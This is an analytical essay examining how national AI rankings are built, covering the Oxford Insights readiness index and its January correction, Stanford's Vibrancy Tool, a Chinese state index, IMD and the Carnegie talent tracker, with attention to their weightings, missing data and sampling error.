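Some scores are hard to interpret because the index has no published rule for missing data. North Korea, which the 2024 edition left out for lack of data, scores 33.77 on Development and Diffusion, above Argentina (32.09) and Croatia (29.92). AI is unlikely to have spread further through North Korean industry than through Croatian industry. Estimates or a few partial indicators probably stand in for most of the North Korean data, but the report does not give enough information to confirm this. Including every country solved the problem of sample exclusion but made missing data harder to see.

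### The correction

The corrected report, dated January 2026, has a notice near the front that it supersedes the December version. In a footnote to the full rankings table, Iida and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier publication "included incorrect scores and rankings" and describe the new data as validated, but they do not explain what went wrong. Oxford Insights had also reissued the 2023 edition, with minor corrections, two weeks after first publishing it.

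By January, others had already published the first ranks. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation had announced the country's 40th place in *+14 spots in a year* (2025), and Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* had put Kazakhstan 60th. Cruz had reported the ranks of several Asian countries, including China's 6th place, and the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais had summarised the results for the top five and the Middle East. These accounts make it possible to compare the two versions. A dash marks a December score that none of them gave, and most of the January scores are calculated from the weights above.

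| Country | December rank | January rank | December score | January score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 87.20 | 88.36 |
| France | 3 | 2 | 77.27 | 80.81 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 3 | 77.64 | 77.75 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 4 | 75.57 | 77.18 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 | – | 76.89 |
| Germany | 5 | 6 | 75.50 | 76.78 |
| Singapore | 7 | 7 | – | 76.41 |
| China | 6 | 8 | 75.55 | 76.27 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 | 19 | 66.87 | 69.86 |
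| Taiwan | 26 | 31 | – | 64.81 |
| Ukraine | 40 | 41 | – | 60.84 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 | 57.76 | 60.51 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 | – | 59.87 |
| Egypt | 51 | 52 | 57.53 | 59.10 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 | – | 56.70 |
| Lebanon | 113 | 117 | 34.38 | 34.26 |
| Djibouti | 153 | 148 | 23.14 | 24.52 |

When six other countries from the same accounts are included, 17 of 23 changed rank, none by more than six places. The corrections were modest, and nobody who knew that Taiwan was "around 30th" was badly misled. But governments and newspapers treat much smaller movements as news.

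China's score rose by 0.7 points in the correction, but its rank fell two places because countries with similar scores gained more. The averages of all nine world regions also rose, by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Three of Lebanon's pillar scores changed (infrastructure, diffusion and resilience) and three did not, and the weights above also reproduce its December total. This suggests that Oxford Insights corrected the underlying data and left the formula alone. Nobody has explained why China, in 6th place in December, had a slightly higher score than Germany, in 5th. Either Credit Libanais or Cruz misprinted a number, or the December ranks did not follow from the scores.

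Some errors remain. Iida and colleagues still say the Philippines rose seven places, which was true of its December rank of 49th, but it is now 43rd, a rise of thirteen. They rank New Zealand 38th in the Pacific chapter and 37th in the full table. The Pacific chapter also gives Australia a score of 73.11, which would place it about 14th, but its pillar scores give 75.73 and the full table ranks it 9th.

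### How firm is eighth place?

In the January version, the countries from 3rd to 8th place are within 1.5 points of each other. One round of error-checking raised France's score by 3.5 points, more than twice that range, so the order of those six countries carries little information.

The weights matter as well. Iida and colleagues give no reason in the report for weighting infrastructure two and a half times as heavily as policy, and Oxford Insights weighted all pillars equally in the earlier three-pillar editions. The table below shows the leading countries' ranks under three other weightings. The first weights all six pillars equally. The second drops Public Sector Adoption and weights the other five equally. The third also drops Adoption but keeps the published weights of the other five in proportion.

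| Country | Published rank | Six pillars, equal | Five pillars, equal | Five pillars, published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| South Korea | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Germany | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Singapore | 7 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| China | 8 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Australia | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
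| Norway | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Canada | 12 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Spain | 13 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

With equal weights on the six pillars, China averages 77.17 and ranks 12th, just behind Spain at 77.93. Without the Adoption pillar, China's average rises to 82.80, behind only the United States at 86.64 and the United Kingdom at 83.30. With the published weights and no Adoption pillar, China also overtakes the United Kingdom.

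China's rank therefore varies from 2nd to 12th. This is an extreme case of a common problem, since Denmark's rank varies from 5th to 13th and the Netherlands' from 4th to 11th. The United States always ranks first, much as the top ranks in PISA are more stable than the middle ones.

The last two columns show how much China's published rank depends on one score. They do not estimate where China belongs, because dropping a country's worst pillar always makes it look better. With the published weights, an Adoption score of 59 instead of 49 would have been enough to put China 3rd, and a score of about 80 would have put it 2nd.

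### Low adoption or poor visibility

China ranks just behind Liechtenstein and just ahead of Burkina Faso on Public Sector Adoption. Iida and colleagues write that China's position in the index "likely understates its true capabilities", though they do not defend its adoption ranking in particular. They give three reasons: the Chinese government discloses little about its initiatives, outsiders have restricted access to data on deployment, and Chinese technology operates largely apart from Western platforms and standards. They also claim that the gap between the United States and China is "almost certainly narrower than the rankings suggest".

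These reasons apply well to the Adoption pillar. A researcher in Britain looking for evidence that a ministry has tested and scaled an AI system will find more for Estonia than for Henan province. Miller and Stirling had already described AI as widespread in Chinese public services in 2019, and use is unlikely to have since fallen to the level of the median country.

The evidence Iida and colleagues give for China's strength is less relevant. It consists of research papers, the DeepSeek and Qwen models, Huawei's chips, state investment in semiconductors and control of rare earths. These concern China's AI industry, and the index already ranks China second in the world on the pillars that cover industry and infrastructure. This evidence doesn't show whether a Chinese tax office or hospital uses AI well. Iida and colleagues seem to have shifted from their own question, about governments and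 the public, to which country is ahead.

Secrecy cannot fully explain China's Adoption score. Russia scores 69.78, Vietnam 73.21 and Saudi Arabia 88.62, and none of these governments is known for openness. The United Kingdom, which publishes a great deal about its use of AI, scores 68.93, below Albania, Tanzania and Uganda. The pillar includes online government services, which Uganda may well have expanded, but it is hard to see how any measure of AI adoption in the public sector could put Uganda ahead of Britain. If the pillar gives odd results for open countries, its result for China may be odd for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

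The low score may also be partly accurate, since the digital divide that Rogerson and colleagues identified in 2022 would limit how many people a Chinese online service reaches. But poor visibility is more likely the main cause, and a score of 49 should not count as evidence that Chinese agencies use little AI.

A better test would ask the agencies themselves, and the OECD does something close to this. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores countries on their answers to a survey about strategies, safeguards and the use of AI in operations, policymaking and public services. The survey relies on governments to report on themselves, and it doesn't cover every major country. Germany and the United States did not take part in the 2025 round, and China is not an OECD member. Readers most want to compare the United States and China, but both are missing from the OECD survey, which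 is the better instrument, and the Government AI Readiness Index measures them poorly.

Oxford Insights has invited governments to submit evidence for the 2026 edition. This should improve the data on those that accept, but it may widen the gap between governments that want outsiders to see their work and those that do not.

### What the index records well

The most dependable information in the index is about which documents a government has published, such as a national AI strategy, a data protection law or a set of ethical principles. Anyone can check whether a document has been published, and the answer does not depend on weights or on the average of a peer group.

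These facts provide a useful history because, unlike the ranks, they can be compared from one year to the next. Rogerson and colleagues found that 70% of high-income countries had published a strategy by 2022, and that 13 of the 17 countries to publish or announce one since the previous edition were middle-income. A year later, Hankins and colleagues found that half of the new or announced strategies came from low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and Rwanda became the first low-income country to publish one. Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia followed in 2024, according to the Tashkent Times. By the 2025 edition, 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had a strategy or were working on one. Fourteen were drafting ethical principles, but only Namibia had published any.

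Puerta Pereira groups the index with measures of AI development and adoption rather than governance. Its makers would probably agree with this grouping, but the adoption data are the weakest part of the index and the policy data are the strongest.

National strategy documents distort the ranking when they carry too much weight. In the three-pillar editions, a national strategy was worth 8.3 points, a twelfth of the total. In 2023 New Zealand had no strategy and came 49th with 60.18 points. If it scored zero on that indicator, as seems likely, publishing a strategy would have lifted it to 25th, whatever the document contained. New Zealand published its first strategy in 2025 and scored 92 on Policy Capacity, level with the Netherlands.

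The Policy Capacity pillar, which replaced the old strategy indicator, also covers funding and international cooperation, and by the calculation above it has a tenth of the weight. Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom have full marks on it, while Switzerland scores 39. A high score is weak evidence that a government is carrying out its plans. Türkiye scores 77, half a point below France, although Iida and colleagues observe that it has yet to fulfil strategy commitments it made several years ago.

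## Composite AI scores from Stanford, Tortoise and a Chinese state institute

The Oxford index ranks governments, while other composite indexes are meant to measure the AI strength of whole countries. The November 2025 release of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool gives the United States 78.60 points, China 36.95 and India 21.59. In July 2026 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state research body, published its Global AI Innovation Index, which gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The two indexes differ by 0.16 points on the United States and by 23.54 points on China.

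### What Stanford adds up

Stanford's 2024 release listed 42 indicators, but Fattorini and colleagues gave three a weight of zero because the data covered fewer than 40% of the countries. Each of the other 39 indicators has a share of the total score equal to its weight within its pillar times the pillar's weight. For private investment, this is 15.87% × 22.86%, or 3.6%.

| Pillar | Weight | What it counts | One indicator and its share of the total |
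|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28.6% | Papers, citations, patents, models, software projects | Notable models, 3.7% |
| Economy | 22.9% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills | Private investment, 3.6% |
| Infrastructure | 17.1% | Chip-part exports, supercomputers, internet speed | Chip-part exports, 4.6% |
| Policy and governance | 11.4% | Strategy, laws, mentions in parliament | Laws passed, 4.4% |
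| Responsible AI | 5.7% | Conference submissions on subjects such as fairness | Submissions to the NeurIPS conference, 1.2% |
| Education | 5.7% | Study programmes taught in English | Number of programmes, 2.6% |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | Volume and tone of social media posts | Tone, 2.2% |
| Diversity | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI workers | The same, 2.9% |

The two indicators with the most weight in the index, at 4.6% each, are exports of semiconductor parts and supercomputer capacity. The export figure covers diodes, transistors and photosensitive devices, a class that includes solar cells. The other two indicators in the same pillar are the number of supercomputers and internet speed, and none of the four is specific to AI. Fattorini and colleagues present their focus on AI-specific data as an advantage over Tortoise's index, but about a sixth of their own index's weight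 goes to this pillar.

Passing AI laws carries more weight than producing notable AI models. The indicator counts enacted bills, so a law that funds AI scores the same as one that restricts it. It would probably miss China's 2023 rules on generative AI, because government agencies issued them. A yes-or-no indicator for having a national strategy is worth 4.4 points, more than the gap between the United Arab Emirates in 5th place and Japan in 9th.

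The United Kingdom earned 2.6 points for mentioning AI in parliamentary proceedings more often than any other country in 2023. China produced 15 notable models that year, and the United States produced 61. If the lowest country produced none, China earned about 0.9 points for its models, a third of what the United Kingdom earned for parliamentary mentions.

The public opinion pillar consists of a country's share of social media posts about AI, the number of such posts, and the balance of positive and negative posts. The first two measure almost the same thing. Together, the three measures carry more weight than private investment.

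These oddities come mostly from weighting in two steps. The research pillar's weight is split among eleven indicators, while the policy pillar's smaller weight is split among only three, so each policy indicator counts for more. The four experts who set the weights probably never decided that a law should count for more than a model.

### Missing countries and missing data

Stanford includes a country if data exist for an average of at least 70% of the indicators over three years. Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey fell short, but the team included them for their "strategic importance" and warned readers to treat their results cautiously. The 36 countries include one in Africa (South Africa) and two in Latin America (Brazil and Mexico). Taiwan is absent, although its factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

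Filling gaps with the median affects some indicators differently from others. Four economic indicators from LinkedIn covered 69% of the countries in 2023, so about eleven countries received the median on each. For a rate such as hiring growth, the median can be near the middle of the scale, which gives a country without data an average score. But median total investment is a tiny fraction of the American figure, so a country without investment data gets a score near zero.

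Some of the sources also cover China unevenly. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards English in the data on study programmes and foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. These indicators make up 9.4% of the total weight. The LinkedIn-based indicators, including the one on gender balance, add another 10.5%, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that LinkedIn's coverage differs between countries. The supercomputer figures come from the Top500 list, which depends on operators submitting their machines, and Chinese centres have submitted few new ones in recent years.

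The tool also has a per-capita version, which Luxembourg leads with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Even the standard version mixes size and density, because some of its indicators are rates. Four of the nine indicators in Stanford's economic competitiveness sub-index are rates, such as the share of AI workers among LinkedIn members. Luxembourg came third on that sub-index with 26.25 points, just behind China with 27.09, although few investors would consider the two AI economies comparable.

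### The 2025 revision

In its 2025 release, Stanford cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven, according to AI Spectrum India, an Indian news site. Education, diversity and workforce data now form a single Talent pillar, and the scores changed a great deal.

| Country | Score in 2024 release | Rank | Score in 2025 release | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 | 1 | 78.60 | 1 |
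| China | 40.17 | 2 | 36.95 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 27.21 | 3 | Below 17.24 | 5 |
| India | 25.54 | 4 | 21.59 | 3 |
| South Korea | 20.48 | 7 | 17.24 | 4 |

Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives South Korea's score and places the United Kingdom just behind South Korea. India and South Korea both lost points but rose in the ranking. The United Kingdom lost at least ten points in a year, more than a third of its score. British AI did not shrink by a third in 2024, so most of that fall must come from the new indicator set or from the leading country widening its lead on the remaining indicators.

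The Indian reports disagree about what happened. AI Spectrum India reports that India climbed from 7th place to 3rd, although the 2024 release ranked it 4th. The 7th place may be a recalculation of the earlier year with the new indicators, or it may be a mistake, since the site says the data run to 2025 and Fattorini and colleagues say they end in 2024. Outlook Business printed the new scores with a description of the old index, which had 42 indicators in eight areas. Stanford HAI's landing page for the tool gives the same old description.

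The November 2025 release appears to be the latest, so a reader who cites it in December 2026 is citing data for 2024.

### The Chinese index

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information has compiled its index with Peking University for seven years. The 2026 edition scores 46 countries on 41 indicators in five dimensions: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. The United States has come first every year and China second for the last six.

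China ranks second on all five dimensions, although it is outside the top two on 18 of the 41 indicators. It still trails the United States in highly cited papers at top AI conferences and in its stock of AI computing power, and the gap in venture investment has grown. An index designed only to flatter China probably wouldn't include these results, but a state institute has an interest in showing that China is catching up. 刘's article gives neither the weights nor the normalisation rule.

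### Agreement on one country only

The agreement on the United States means less than it seems to. A country that leads on an indicator normally gets full marks for it, and the United States probably leads on the indicators that carry most of the weight in both indexes. Many different scoring rules would therefore give it a score near 78.

The second country's score depends much more on the scaling rule. Stanford rescales the raw figures, while Oxford Insights first takes the logarithm of the most skewed ones. The table applies both rules to two of Stanford's indicators for 2023, assuming the lowest country has a value of zero.

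| Indicator | United States | China | China's score, Stanford's rule | China's score, logarithm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment ($bn) | 67.22 | 7.76 | 12 | 51 |
| Notable AI models | 61 | 15 | 25 | 67 |

The American score is 100 in every case. China gains about 40 points on each indicator without any change in the data.

The Chinese institute appears to use a gentler scale of this sort, or to measure more things relative to a country's size. Its indicators include AI patents per person. The United Kingdom's score for venture investment rose by nearly 35 points in one year. If the institute applied Stanford's rule to dollar totals, that rise would have required new British investment worth about a third of the American total.

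China leads the third-placed country by 20.5 points in the Chinese index, which puts that country at 39.99. Third place in Stanford's index scores 21.59. Since the Chinese index also scores third place higher, favouritism towards China cannot explain the whole difference.

A rough calculation separates the two causes. China is 27% of the way from third place to first in Stanford's index and 53% of the way in the Chinese index. If it had also been 27% of the way up in the Chinese index, it would have scored about 50 there. So about 13 of the 23.5 points between China's two scores come from a scale that gives higher scores to every country below the leader. The other 10 or so come from factors that affect China in particular, such as the choice and weight of indicators. These figures are approximate because the third country may not be the same in both indexes.

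Stanford's sub-indexes show how much the choice of indicators can matter. Its Innovation Index keeps the full index's indicators for papers, patents, models, software projects and infrastructure, but drops those for investment, laws and social media. For 2023 it gave the United States 79.20 and China 53.08, a gap of 26 points. The gap in the Chinese institute's index for the same year was 22 points.

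### What a point means

According to the institute, the gap between the United States and China narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the two countries' scores (78.44 − 60.49 = 17.95). The results in Stanford's releases are very different.

| Year of data | Gap in Stanford's index | Gap in the Chinese index |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29.89 | 22.02 |
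| 2024 | 41.65 | 19.96 |
| 2025 | – | 17.95 |

The two indexes differed by eight points on the size of the American lead for 2023 and by nearly 22 points for 2024. Much of the present disagreement therefore appeared in the year Stanford replaced its indicator set. Neither column alone shows how the gap between the two countries changed, because Stanford's method changed and the Chinese scores are comparable over time only if the institute applied the same 41 indicators and 46 countries to all three years, which is unclear.

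Suppose it did. A point still has no unit. When the United States leads on an indicator and the lowest country is near zero, min-max normalisation makes the gap

gap = 100 × (1 − China's value / US value)

so the gap measures a ratio. If American computing power grows from 100 units to 200 and China's from 20 to 50, the gap falls from 80 points to 75, while the distance between them grows from 80 units to 150. A forecaster interested in who can train the largest model would care about the distance, and the index would report that China was catching up.

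The gap in total scores narrowed by 4.07 points in two years. With equal weights, this means the gaps on the 41 indicators narrowed by a combined 167 points. The institute names four indicators on which the gap shrank by more than ten points each: the prevalence of data centres, AI patents per person, the number of high-impact machine-learning models, and activity in open-source projects. A ten-point reduction on each would account for about one point of the 4.07. The rest came from larger reductions on the same four or from indicators the institute did not name.

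The claim is believable if it means that China gained more ground on these indicators than it lost. It does not follow that China closed a fifth of the American lead in AI, although 4.07 is nearly a fifth of 22.02, or that the gap will keep narrowing by two points a year and close in about 2034. The change is also modest for a composite index, since correcting errors in the Oxford index raised France's score by 3.5 points within a month or so.

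Points are even less comparable across indexes. Switzerland came 9th with 93.55 points in the 2026 ranking by IMD, a business school in Lausanne, while China is 2nd in Stanford's with 36.95.

### Tortoise and the question of size

Tortoise Media's Global AI Index accounts for country size more explicitly than the other two. It reports both scale, a country's total AI capacity, and intensity, that capacity relative to population or economy. Scale is more useful for judging which country could build the most powerful systems, while intensity comes closer to measuring how thoroughly a country has adopted AI.

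A ranking that combines scale and intensity depends on how much weight each gets. Stanford's total and per-person scores can stand in for the two. The United States scores 70.06 on totals and 27.29 per person, while Singapore scores 18.15 and 43.72. The United States stays ahead of Singapore until intensity carries about 76% of the weight. A much smaller shift in weight would change Singapore's place among lower-ranked countries, whose total scores are close together.

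Tortoise's index expanded from 62 countries to 83 between the two editions. As in PISA, new entrants can push a country down the table without any real change in that country, so comparisons between the editions make sense only for countries in both.

Fattorini and colleagues counted 122 indicators in Tortoise's index and 42 in their own, but some publishers count a total and its per-person version as two indicators, which may explain some of the difference. They describe Tortoise's indicators as a mixture of AI measures and non-AI measures, such as total public spending on research, but don't give the proportion. General measures like this raise the scores of rich countries with strong universities, regardless of what those countries do with AI. They also say Tortoise's data is not publicly available, so outsiders can't rebuild the score.

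The 83-country edition of Tortoise's Global AI Index dates from September 2024. Tortoise bought The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, the following year. WITSA, an international alliance of technology trade associations, now has an index with the same name, which could mislead anyone searching for Tortoise's latest results. WITSA's *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* introduces this index, which has 83 indicators in seven pillars. WITSA deliberately publishes no overall ranking, but it gives each economy a single Ecosystem Development Score, which readers could use to rank them.

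### IMD adds "AI" to its title

IMD has long ranked countries by digital competitiveness. In November 2026, its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) changed both the name and the contents of the list.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Economies | 69 | 70 |
| Main factors | Knowledge, technology, future readiness | Governance, technology and infrastructure, efficiency, workforce development, values |
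| Sub-factors, equally weighted | 9 at 11.1% each | 15 at 6.67% each |
| Criteria | 61 | 88 |
| Weight of executive survey | One third | One third |

According to IMD's 2025 and 2026 pages, both titled *The detailed methodology behind the ranking*, a third of each year's result depends on what business executives say about conditions in the economies studied.

Switzerland shows the effect of the change. IMD's *Switzerland leads 69 nations in digital competitiveness* (2025) ranked it first. Inside IT's *Schweiz fällt zurück bei Digitalisierung* (2026) reported a fall from 1st to 9th in 2026, while ICTjournal's *Compétitivité numérique et IA* (2026) reported a fall from 3rd to 9th. According to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026), IMD recalculated the earlier scores for the new structure and does not consider the new results directly comparable with the 2025 report. Both reports can be right,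 since third place is probably the recalculated 2025 rank.

On that reading, Switzerland lost two places to the new structure and six to real change. But the second figure is doubtful. ICTjournal reports that in one year Switzerland fell from 3rd to 31st on digital and AI governance and from 11th to 28th on AI adoption, and Swiss government did not deteriorate that fast. Inside IT reported that IMD attributed the fall to new criteria on the use of AI in administration and business. Most likely, many of these criteria had no 2025 figures, so the recalculated list left them out and Switzerland fell when they were added. Recalculating past ranks is still better than comparing the new index's ranks with the old one's, as Oxford did.

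The new criteria include AI laws adopted, implementation of a national AI strategy, AI use in cities and public trust in AI. Switzerland ranks first for its general regulatory framework but 37th for AI laws, which raises the question of whether a country with good general law needs many AI laws. ThaiPublica's summary credits the American first place partly to relaxed regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a criterion that ranks countries by the AI laws they have passed.

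News agencies now treat the list as an AI ranking. ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y Singapur, las dos economías mejor preparadas para la IA* (2026), a wire story, describes the United States as the economy best prepared for AI and places China seventh. A year earlier, the same series ranked digital competitiveness, and Switzerland came first.

### What published weights make possible

Stanford can defend its tool well against much of this criticism because it publishes the definitions, weights and data coverage of each indicator. Users can also download the figures and adjust every indicator and pillar on a slider from 0 to 10. The weaknesses in the 2024 release are easy to find because Fattorini and colleagues list them in an appendix. The Chinese index may have similar weaknesses, but nobody can check without its weights and normalisation rule.

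The published numbers also show which results are solid. In 2023 China received nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States, so it scored 100 on that indicator and the United States about 33. How much weight would patents need for China to draw level overall? If λ is the extra weight on patents, the two countries tie when

(1 − λ) × 29.89 = λ × 67

which gives λ ≈ 0.31. With the weight they already had, patents would need about a third of the whole index instead of 3.3%. Hardly anyone would defend that, so the American first place in the 2024 release does not depend on fine judgements about weights.

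Third place may depend on how the pillars are weighted. The United Kingdom beat India by 1.67 points, and it earned at least 2.6 points from the education pillar by leading the world in English-language AI study programmes. If a user sets that pillar's weight to zero, India overtakes the United Kingdom unless India had earned more than about one point from it. India also ranked first in the world for citations of AI conference papers, ahead of the United States and China, which suggests that the underlying database counts many conferences that leading researchers do not attend.

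Fattorini and colleagues advise readers to interpret ranks below the top few places flexibly, because only nine points separated 3rd place from 10th. They have also proposed averaging over three or five years to keep one unusual figure from changing a country's rank. Another proposed feature would let users try different ways of filling gaps in the data.

Sliders can only reweight the data that Stanford has collected, so they can't add degrees taught in other languages.

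## Counting elite researchers from one conference

Talent counts avoid the weights and scales of a composite index, because every entry is a person. The best known is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, started in 2020. It counts top-tier AI researchers, meaning people with papers accepted at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine-learning conference. The first edition covered the 2019 conference, and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the 2022 one. MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang revived the series at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and published a third edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026.

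Ma and Yang found that 41% of these researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier, the shares were 27% in China and 46% in the United States.

### Three editions

For the first two editions, MacroPolo drew accepted papers at random and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. MacroPolo recorded where each author had studied and now worked, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. It treated the country of an author's first degree as their country of origin, regardless of nationality or birthplace.

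Ma and Yang kept the conference and the definitions but changed how they collected the biographies. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used OpenReview, where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and researchers enter their own career histories. AI coding tools processed the records, and people checked the results. This gave them a much larger sample of 10,280 authors, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of an article by Ma from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

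The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Matt Sheehan worked on the first edition.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Sample | 175 papers, 675 authors | 186 papers, 867 authors | 10,280 authors |
| Authors working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
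| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Authors with a first degree from the US | 20% | – | 13% |
| Chinese-origin authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China's retention rate, shown in the last row, was still below the American rate of 89% and South Korea's 77% in 2025, but above Europe's 60%.

Sheehan and Zhuang give different shares for the 2022 baseline, 42% for the United States and 28% for China instead of 46% and 27%. This may be because MacroPolo recorded both the country where a researcher worked and the country where the employer had its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could count for either China or the United States.

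### What a net gain of 2,145 means

Ma and Yang also report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. This sounds like a year's migration. The published shares suggest that it is something else:

net gain = N × (share working in the country − share with a first degree from it)

where N is the size of the sample. For the United States, 10,280 × (34.2% − 13%) is about 2,180, and for China, 10,280 × (40.6% − 57%) is about −1,690. Rounding in the shares explains the small differences from the published numbers. A professor who left Wuhan for Illinois in 1998 and had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025 therefore counts towards the American gain "in 2025". The numbers also describe the sample, which is 40% of the authors, and not the whole conference.

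Expressed as a share of the sample, the gain can be compared between editions.

| Net gain or loss, as a share of all authors | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +39 points | +21 points |
| China | −18 points | −17 points |
| All other countries together | −21 points | −4 points |

The American net gain has nearly halved since 2019. China's net loss has barely changed because China now both employs and educates far more of these researchers. The biggest change is in the rest of the world, which had a net loss of about a fifth of the whole sample and now loses very little. This is easy to miss when comparing only the United States and China. The 2019 figures come from only 175 papers, but the 18-point fall in the American gain is more than twice what sampling error would explain.

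The third edition also reports that for every researcher of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) uses the 30-to-1 ratio, while 凤凰网 leads with the 41% who work in China. Both headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of who is ahead.

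The undergraduate-degree proxy is also weakest for this ratio. Someone born in Shanghai who studied at Berkeley and went home counts as an American working in China, so the "foreign" recruits may include returning Chinese citizens. *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* points out that the proxy also leaves out researchers who were born in China but took their first degree in the United States, and so underestimates how much American AI relies on Chinese-born people. MacroPolo's earlier *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) had the opposite problem because it sampled authors with Chinese surnames, which included people whose families left China generations ago.

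A first degree is a reasonable measure of which country's universities train researchers, but a much weaker indicator of where a researcher feels at home or might move next. In 2023, MacroPolo wrote that 42% of top-tier researchers were "foreign nationals" working abroad, although it had collected data on degrees, not nationalities.

### Seven points of sampling error

MacroPolo gave its 2022 estimates a margin of error of 7 points at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the margin around a share p in a random sample of size n is

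margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is widest when p is one half, where the formula simplifies to 0.98/√n. This gives 3.3 points if the sample is all 867 authors and 7.2 points if it is the 186 papers. Adjusting for the pool of only 2,671 papers from which the 186 were drawn lowers the 7.2 to 6.9. So MacroPolo's 7-point margin comes from treating each paper, not each author, as one observation.

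That is the cautious choice, and a sensible one. MacroPolo drew papers at random, and the authors came along in groups. Co-authors often share a laboratory, so if the first author of a paper works at Tsinghua University, the second probably works in China as well and adds little new information. Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of authors per paper, about 4.7, and ρ measures how similar co-authors are in the country where they work. If co-authors were no more likely than strangers to work in the same country, ρ would be 0 and the sample would be as precise as one of 867 independent authors. If each paper's co-authors all worked in the same country, ρ would be 1 and the sample would be only as precise as one of 186. With ρ at 0.5, the equivalent is about 306 independent authors, and the margin is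 5.6 points. The true margin is between 3.3 and 7.2 points.

The margin of error for a change between two editions combines the margins of both, as with changes in PISA scores. The table cautiously counts each paper as one observation, and for retention it counts only the share of papers that corresponds to Chinese-origin authors. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal place.

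| Change from 2022 to 2025 | Size | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the US | −12.2 points | 7.3 |
| Share working in China | +13.5 points | 6.5 |
| Share with a first degree from China | +11 points | 7.3 |
| China's retention rate | +12 points | 10.6 |

All four changes exceed their margins of error, though the rise in retention only just does. If the American share in 2022 was 42%, as Sheehan and Zhuang report, the American fall shrinks to 7.8 points and also only just exceeds its margin. China's rise comfortably exceeds its margin with either baseline. So does the American lead in 2022, which is 19 points against a margin of about 12 for the difference between the two shares.

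The fall in the ratio from 46 to 30 is not reliable evidence of a change. About 400 of the 867 authors in the 2022 sample worked in the United States, and 38% of them, roughly 150, had a first degree from China. A ratio of 46 to 1 therefore means that only about three people in the sample had a first degree from the United States and worked in China. If MacroPolo had happened to draw five, the ratio would have been about 30 to 1 in 2022 as well.

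### Ten thousand biographies

Sampling error is small in the 2025 sample. The formula gives a margin of 0.98/√10,280, or about 1 point, and even with one observation per paper the margin would be about 1.3 points. China's lead of 6.4 points is several times larger. But the formula assumes that the 10,280 authors are a random draw from all 25,677, and a larger sample would not correct any bias in how they were selected.

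Stan writes that Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 authors "with full career histories". If authors needed a complete history to be included, the sample consists of people who fill in their profiles, and nobody knows whether such people are equally common in both countries. Even a modest imbalance would matter, because the authors outside the sample make up 60% of the total. If the United States led among them by 4.3 points, the two countries would be tied overall.

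Errors by the AI tools are less worrying. To create a false Chinese lead, the tools would have had to place about one in twelve US-based authors in China, with no errors in the other direction, and the human checkers would have had to miss those errors.

An independent count in The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* gives a better sense of how large these problems are. The journalists drew 600 papers at random from the 2025 conference and traced almost 4,000 authors using AI and manual searches.

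| 2025 conference | Carnegie China | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the US | 34% | 32% |
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
| First degree from the US | 13% | 12% |
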